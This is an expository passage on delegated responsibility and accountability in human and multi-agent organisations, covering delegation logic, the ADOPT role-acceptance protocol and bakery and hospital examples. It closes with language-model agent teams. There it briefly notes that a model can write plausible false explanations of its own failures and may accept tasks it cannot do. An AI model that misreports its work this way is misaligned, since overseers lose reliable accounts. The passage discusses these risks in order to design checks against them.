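Hidden responsibility may not matter much to a publisher that only wants compensation, which it can claim from the first agency. It matters more if the publisher wants to prevent another mistake, because it may need to know whether the translator misread a number or an agency skipped the final check. Conte and Paolucci suggest using computer simulations to compare the structures for different kinds of task, but don't say which is better.

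### One task and three people

Suppose a hospital's board asks Ruth, the head of maintenance, for a safety report on a boiler by Friday. She asks Omar to write it, and he asks Lena. Each of them accepts. Lena forgets, and on Friday there is no report.

| Person | Answers to | Has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | Omar | why she didn't write the report |
| Omar | Ruth | why there is no report, why he chose Lena and whether he checked on her |
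| Ruth | the board | why there is no report, why she chose Omar and whether she checked on him |

Ruth and Omar remain responsible because, as Conte and Paolucci argue, an agent can delegate a task and still be responsible for it. The board asked Ruth and was counting on her. Lena made no promise to the board, which may never have heard of her.

A chain divides costs differently from a group that shares a task. Suppose the three are independent contractors and the missing report costs the hospital €3,000. If they had shared the task equally, each might pay €1,000. In the chain, the hospital claims €3,000 from Ruth, who claims it from Omar, who claims it from Lena. If Lena has no money, Omar bears the loss, which seems fair because he chose her.

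Now suppose the boiler bursts and injures a patient, and the report would have led the hospital to shut the boiler down. The patient gave nobody a task but can demand an explanation from anyone with primary responsibility for the injury, like the sailors whose ship ran aground while the lighthouse keeper slept. That may include Lena, though the board would normally have to go through Ruth and Omar to get an explanation from her. Omar's primary responsibility is greater if he noticed on Thursday that Lena hadn't started.

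### A logic of delegation

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, give formal rules for chains like this one. They distinguish responsibility for a state of affairs from responsibility for an action:

- S(x, A) means that x is responsible for the state of affairs A.
- T(x, a) means that x is responsible for the performance of action a, whether x does it or gets someone else to.

If Ruth successfully delegates the writing of the report to Omar, she is responsible for a state of affairs in which Omar is responsible for an action: S(Ruth, T(Omar, report)). Two rules then apply:

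S(x, T(y, a)) → T(y, a)

S(x, T(y, a)) → T(x, a)

The first rule makes Omar responsible for the writing of the report, and the second makes Ruth responsible for it too. The second rule expresses an old legal principle that whoever acts through another person acts himself, which Norman and Reed take from the logician Chellas. When Omar delegates to Lena, the same rules make both of them responsible. All three are then responsible, and adding more people to the chain would not release anyone.

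However, these rules apply only to success, because S(x, A) implies that A is true and T(x, a) implies that somebody did a. If Lena never writes the report, T(Lena, report) is false, and so are the corresponding statements about Omar and Ruth. The formulas therefore show only who deserves credit for a finished report. Who must answer for a missing one depends on the obligations that the orders created, which Norman and Reed represent separately as commitments between the agents.

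Delegating a task is also different from making it possible for someone to do harm. Norman and Reed describe a mental health consultant who releases a patient from a closed ward. The patient then goes home and murders his family. Under the weaker of two rules they consider, the consultant is responsible for making the murders possible. Under the stronger rule, the consultant could become responsible for the murders themselves. They think that most legal systems would reject the stronger rule, and that a charge of negligence would depend on what the consultant knew about the danger. This is close to Conte and Paolucci's view that the man who lends his car is responsible for an accident only if he could have foreseen it.

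The two theories disagree about agents who merely let something happen. Norman and Reed give another example in which Autumn Jane decides not to stop someone from throwing a mud pie at her, and they doubt that this decision alone makes her responsible for the throw. But if the pie were about to injure somebody else, Conte and Paolucci would hold her responsible to some degree because she could have prevented the injury. The logic of delegation is therefore a better model of task-based responsibility than of primary responsibility.

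### Limits on passing a task on

If Ruth chose Omar because he writes the best reports, she won't want him to give the job to Lena. Norman and Reed let her add a condition to the order that Omar must be responsible for the report and must not be responsible for anyone else being responsible for it.

The wording allows someone else to have the same task by coincidence. If the board has separately asked Lena for a report on the same boiler, Omar hasn't broken his instructions, because he didn't give her the task. Ruth could instead require him to delegate, as a customer does when she is unhappy with a builder's plastering and tells him to find someone who can do it properly.

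To decide whether Omar has carried out an order, Norman and Reed use the philosopher Hamblin's idea of wholehearted satisfaction. An order is satisfied in a minimal sense if the required result occurs. An agent satisfies an order wholeheartedly if, from the moment the order is received, the agent always has at least a partial plan for achieving the result and acts on that plan. Suppose Omar forgets about the report, but a clerk finds one Omar wrote for another purpose and sends it to the board. The order is satisfied in the minimal sense, but Omar hasn't satisfied it wholeheartedly.

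This standard fits delegation well because it lets Omar carry out the order without writing anything himself. He could ask Lena, check on her progress and take over if she falls ill. If he asked her and then stopped thinking about it, with no way of finding out if she forgot, he might still have a plan in Hamblin's sense, but it would be a poor one.

### Orders to a group

An order may also go to several people at once. Norman and Reed distinguish orders that every member of a group must carry out from orders that at least one member must carry out, and consider two readings of each. The table applies these readings to two colleagues.

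| Order | Weaker reading | Stronger reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both submit your timesheets | each is responsible for one timesheet | each is responsible for both timesheets |
| One of you prepare a presentation | at least one of them is responsible for it | each is responsible for making sure that at least one of them prepares it |

Under the weaker reading of the second order, each colleague can leave the presentation to the other, as Mary and Ron might with the fax. The stronger reading prevents this, much as Conte and Paolucci's collective responsibility does.

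Norman and Reed also prefer the stronger reading for the first order, since they want a model of people working as a team. This is less convincing, because most offices would rather have one person send a reminder than make everyone responsible for everyone's timesheet. In an office of ten people, the stronger reading creates a hundred responsibilities, whereas the weaker reading creates ten, one for each timesheet.

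An order can also set a minimum number of people. Suppose at least two of three colleagues must attend a meeting. Each of the three is responsible for making sure that some pair attends. If one colleague falls ill, only one pair is left, so the other two know without a new order that they must both go.

Norman and Reed leave an organisation's hierarchy out of these definitions. If a chief executive tells her heads of department to cut costs by 10%, her order applies only to them. When one of them tells his staff to travel less, he gives a new order, which hers helps to justify. A full account of a layered organisation must therefore also explain who is entitled to give orders to whom.

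### Power, information and supervision

An organisation chart usually shows one kind of connection between roles, but at least three affect responsibility. Suppose Omar's role has each of them in turn over Lena's:

- *Power*: when Omar gives Lena a task that he knows is his, she acquires an obligation to do it.
- *Coordination*: when Omar tells Lena something he knows, she comes to know it too.
- *Control*: when Omar checks Lena's work, he learns whether she has done it, and if she hasn't, he acquires an obligation to do it himself.

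These connections can exist separately. If Omar has power over Lena but no reliable way to inform her, he can give her an obligation that she doesn't know about. In a formal model of such an organisation, Lena can cause the failure by not doing her task and still not be to blame. She is to blame only if she also knew that her inaction would break an obligation and that she could have avoided this by acting.

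The same distinction applies to Tom, the fire warden who never got the email appointing him. If his job gave the manager power over him, he had the task but was not to blame for neglecting it. Another view is that he never had the task because he hadn't accepted it. On both views, the manager should have made sure he knew.

Accountability is harder to define in terms of these connections. Intuitively, Lena caused the failure, but the board should hold Ruth to account because it gave her the task. In the formal model, however, an agent is accountable only if they had the task from the beginning and are to blame for the failure. Ruth isn't to blame if she reasonably believed that Omar would deliver, and neither Omar nor Lena had the task at the beginning. Nobody is then accountable to the board, although all three accepted the job.

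The model should require knowledge for blame but not for accountability. The board can ask Ruth what happened before anyone knows whether she did anything wrong, and her answer may clear her. This fits Conte and Paolucci's view that giving reasons comes before bearing the consequences.

Control can give lazy supervisors a reason not to check on tasks. If Omar checks on Thursday and finds no report, he has to write it, but he never acquires that obligation if he doesn't check. To prevent this, the organisation has to make checking a task in its own right. The hospital's plan should specify who inspects the boiler, who writes the report, who informs them, and who checks their progress and when.

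### Writing responsibilities into roles

Engineers who build multi-agent systems often specify these duties before any agent exists. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accountability in multi-agent organizations* that in the Gaia design method, a role's responsibilities define what the role does. The two kinds are liveness responsibilities, which require the role to bring something about, and safety responsibilities, which require it to prevent something. For example, a boiler attendant may have to light the boiler every morning and keep its pressure from exceeding a limit.

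A role normally needs both kinds. An attendant who only has to keep the boiler's pressure low can do so by never lighting it, which leaves the wards cold, while one who only has to produce heat may ignore the pressure gauge.

A safety responsibility resembles primary responsibility because both are about preventing harm. But the attendant has a safety responsibility because of his role, and he must watch the gauge even when nothing seems wrong. A cleaner who happens to see the needle in the red zone has only primary responsibility. She ought to tell someone, but she had no duty to check the gauge.

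Designers also have to decide how much a safety responsibility covers. Norman and Reed distinguish an agent's responsibility for not doing something itself, for ensuring that nobody does it, and for preventing a state of affairs. The attendant might only have to avoid raising the pressure too far himself, or he might also have to stop other people from touching the valve. On the widest interpretation, he must keep the pressure below the limit even when a faulty pipe is raising it. If the instructions just say "no excess pressure", he and the hospital may disagree about which responsibility he accepted.

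Assigning a duty to a role doesn't ensure that the agent in that role has accepted it, so some systems add a separate step for acceptance. In MOISE, a framework for organisations of agents, an agent explicitly commits to a set of goals before the organisation obliges it to achieve them.

### A protocol for accepting a role

Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, in *The AThOS Project*, describe a fuller procedure called ADOPT. They designed it for organisations whose members are programs acting for people or firms. One firm usually can't inspect another firm's program, so the organisation needs another basis for relying on it. The protocol has eight steps:

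1. The agent commits itself to play a role, with a stated list of powers, if the organisation accepts it.
2. The organisation accepts the agent.
3. The agent commits itself to use those powers when the organisation requires it.
4. The organisation commits itself to assign the agent a goal, with agreed provisions, if the agent accepts the goal.
5. The agent commits itself to achieve the goal if the organisation assigns it and supplies the provisions.
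6. The organisation assigns the goal.
7. The organisation supplies the provisions.
8. The agent achieves the goal.

The first three steps establish the role, and the other five concern a particular task. A provision is anything the agent needs for the task, such as materials, money or another agent's finished work. The agent and the organisation negotiate the provisions by any method before step 4.

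The protocol satisfies Conte and Paolucci's requirement of awareness and acceptance more thoroughly than their own definition does. The agent learns what powers the role includes before taking it, and it has to answer only for goals it has explicitly accepted. Baldoni and colleagues explain that a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, can verify that the organisation never assigns a goal the agent hasn't accepted. *Computational accountability in MAS organizations with ADOPT* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) also presents a working implementation.

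The case of a painter who has agreed to paint a wall white for a fixed price shows why provisions matter. Another worker prepares the wall, but fills the holes with dark filler left over from an earlier job. The painter now needs more paint than he allowed for and can't do the work at the agreed price. Baldoni and colleagues find it hard to say who should answer for this. The painter assumed the surface would be white, the other worker didn't ask whether the colour mattered, and the organisation didn't require them to talk to each other.

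Under ADOPT, the painter would ask for a white surface as a provision. If the organisation agreed, it would add this condition to the other worker's task. That worker would have to accept the condition before starting, so she would know not to use dark filler. If she used it anyway, she would have to answer for both the badly prepared wall and the painting that depended on it.

### When an agent lacks the means

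The protocol also determines who has to answer when an agent can't do its task:

| What is missing | Who has to answer |
|---|---|
| An ability needed to use the role's powers | the agent, because it committed itself to use them |
| A provision that the organisation promised | the organisation |
| A provision that the agent needed but didn't request | the agent |
| Any way to achieve the goal, so that no agent offers to try | nobody, because nobody accepted the goal |

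The third row covers the courier who promises to deliver a document to an island without knowing that the ferries have stopped. ADOPT treats his promise as a declaration that he can deliver it with the resources he has requested. If he should have asked for a boat, or if the delivery was impossible even with one, he has to answer for that declaration. In Baldoni and colleagues' view, the organisation is entitled to believe what its agents declare.

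This is harsh on a courier stopped by a storm nobody had forecast, unless he only has to explain what happened. Baldoni and colleagues point out that penalties have little use when an agent did its best and something beyond its control stopped it. The organisation needs information about the storm so that somebody can make another plan.

The protocol works well only if agents know their own abilities fairly well. In *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, an agent that takes on a role's responsibilities declares that it is aware of its duties and has a plan for carrying them out. The declaration doesn't prove that the plan works, or even that the agent can carry it out, so the organisation finds out whether it was true only when it needs the agent to act.

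### Getting an explanation from the right agent

An agent can accept a task and then fail at it without anyone being told. Baldoni and colleagues criticise systems that respond to a failure by giving the same agent the same obligation again, which won't help if the agent failed because a part was missing. *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, notes that when individual agents fail in a critical situation, the whole system usually fails too.

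The proposed remedy is to specify who can request an account from whom. In the 2022 version, an accountability agreement names the agent that gives the account, the agent that may ask for it, the task it covers, and the condition that must be met before the second agent can ask.

Baldoni and colleagues use a bakery as an example. Mike kneads the dough, Bart heats the oven and bakes the bread, and Sheila sells it. The owner, Harold, does none of this. A customer who has placed an order may ask Harold about any stage of the work. If she asks about the baking, Harold has to ask Bart.

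Harold's agreement with the customer isn't enough, because he might be unable to find out what happened. Baldoni and colleagues therefore require that every basic task have a responsible agent, and that anyone who has to account for a larger process be able to get accounts of all its parts. They prove that, under these conditions, a chain of agreements leads from the customer to the agent responsible for each part of the process.

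This largely solves the problem of hidden responsibility. The customer doesn't need to know that Bart exists, as long as each person in the chain can question the next. A publisher could use the same method to trace the mistake on page 90 by requiring each agency to obtain accounts from those it hires.

The account also has to reach someone who can act on it. In the bakery, Harold has the task of handling baking failures. If something goes wrong, he learns from Bart's account that the bread isn't ready and can use the information in it to decide what to do next. Baldoni and colleagues go further and have the organisation request an account automatically when certain exceptional events occur, so Harold can learn of a problem without first suspecting one.

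The proof shows that Bart's account can reach Harold, but not that Bart will tell the truth. Baldoni and colleagues define an account as a sequence of events relevant to the task, so Harold can check it against the oven's temperature log or what Sheila saw. Reasons, such as Bart's claim that he was trying to save fuel, are harder to check, but Conte and Paolucci require them as well because two agents may have done the same thing with very different excuses.

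### Roles for language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually get their roles in a team from written instructions. A developer may tell one agent to act as the manager, another as a programmer and a third as a tester. This resembles step 6 of ADOPT, in which the organisation assigns a goal, but it skips the earlier steps in which the agent learns about the role, asks for what it needs and accepts.

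The distinction between power, coordination and control helps explain what such instructions set up. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, the manager had power over the coders, but the coders had no direct coordination with one another. The safety lead had something like control, because it had to look for faults in the others' work and repair them.

The experiment also shows that a formal logic can't predict which instruction will lead agents to act, even though it can show which responsibilities follow from each one. Appointing a single lead helped, while making every coder responsible for everything did not, although it creates more responsibilities.

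Tracing a failure in such a team begins with the instructions. Suppose a finished program has a serious fault and nobody tested it. If the tester received instructions to test it, the failure began with the tester. If the manager divided up the work without assigning any testing, the manager is responsible for the omission, though every coder may have done its own task. If the manager assigned the testing but its message never arrived, the failure was in coordination. Developers can't distinguish these cases from the final program alone, so they also need the instructions, the messages and a record of what each agent did.

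An agent's explanation of its own failure is weaker evidence than the record, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything, including a mistake it didn't make. Developers should therefore check the explanation against the record, as Harold would check Bart's against the temperature log.

### Does following an instruction amount to accepting a role?

If a developer tells an agent to act as a tester and it tests the program, it has task-based responsibility by Conte and Paolucci's standard only if it was aware of the role and willing to take it. One proposal is to judge awareness and willingness entirely by behaviour, so that the agent counts as having accepted the role if it does what an agent that had accepted it would do.

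People already judge each other by behaviour, which is the best argument for a behavioural test. When Mary promises to send John's fax, he can judge her only by her words and past conduct. Singh's public commitments work the same way, and ADOPT relies on declarations because organisations often can't inspect an agent's code.

A good test would check more than whether the agent says "accepted" and finishes one task. A short script that replies "accepted" to every message would pass the first part. Hamblin's idea of wholehearted satisfaction suggests a stricter standard, because it requires the agent to keep pursuing the result as circumstances change. The developer could remove the testing agent's usual data and see whether it looks for other data or reports the problem. She could also give it an unrelated job halfway through and see whether it returns to the testing, or have another agent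 claim that the tests are complete and see whether the testing agent checks.

The main objection is that acceptance means little from an agent that never refuses. Suppose a manager offers an agent 100 tasks, of which it can do 60. If it accepts all 100, the manager learns nothing from its acceptance, since the chance that it can do an accepted task is still 60%. If it accepts those 60 and declines 30 of the 40 it can't do, the chance rises to 60 in 70, or about 86%. ADOPT depends on agents being selective. An organisation can conclude that a goal is impossible if no agent offers to achieve it, but it can't identify impossible goals this way if its agents offer to do everything.

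Developers can make this objection another part of the test by measuring whether an agent's refusals match its abilities and whether it asks for missing provisions before it starts. An agent that accepts impossible tasks as readily as feasible ones would fail, however obedient it is.

A second objection, harder to answer in this way, is that a developer might train an agent to decline tasks it can't do without leaving it free to decline tasks it can do but doesn't want. The agent would then resemble a conscript who performs his duties well but never agreed to serve. His good performance doesn't show that he was willing. If acceptance matters because it respects an agent's own choice, a behavioural test of competence doesn't measure what matters.

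But acceptance also tells other agents whom they can rely on, which is the more important reason it matters in most organisations of programs. The behavioural test is adequate for this purpose, because a manager agent needs to know whether the tester agent understands its task, will keep working on it and will report a failure. If the tester does these things reliably, the manager can rely on it and ask it for an account. The test gives much less support to blaming or punishing the agent, because those responses usually assume that it could have chosen differently and has something to lose.

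The person who set up the team has to answer for the task whatever the result of the behavioural test. Suppose a firm has promised a client a tested program, and an employee assigns the testing to an agent. If the agent fails the behavioural test, it never accepted the task, and the employee still has to do all of it. If the agent passes, the employee, like Ruth, has delegated the task but still has to answer for it. In both cases, if the program doesn't work, the client can ask the firm why.
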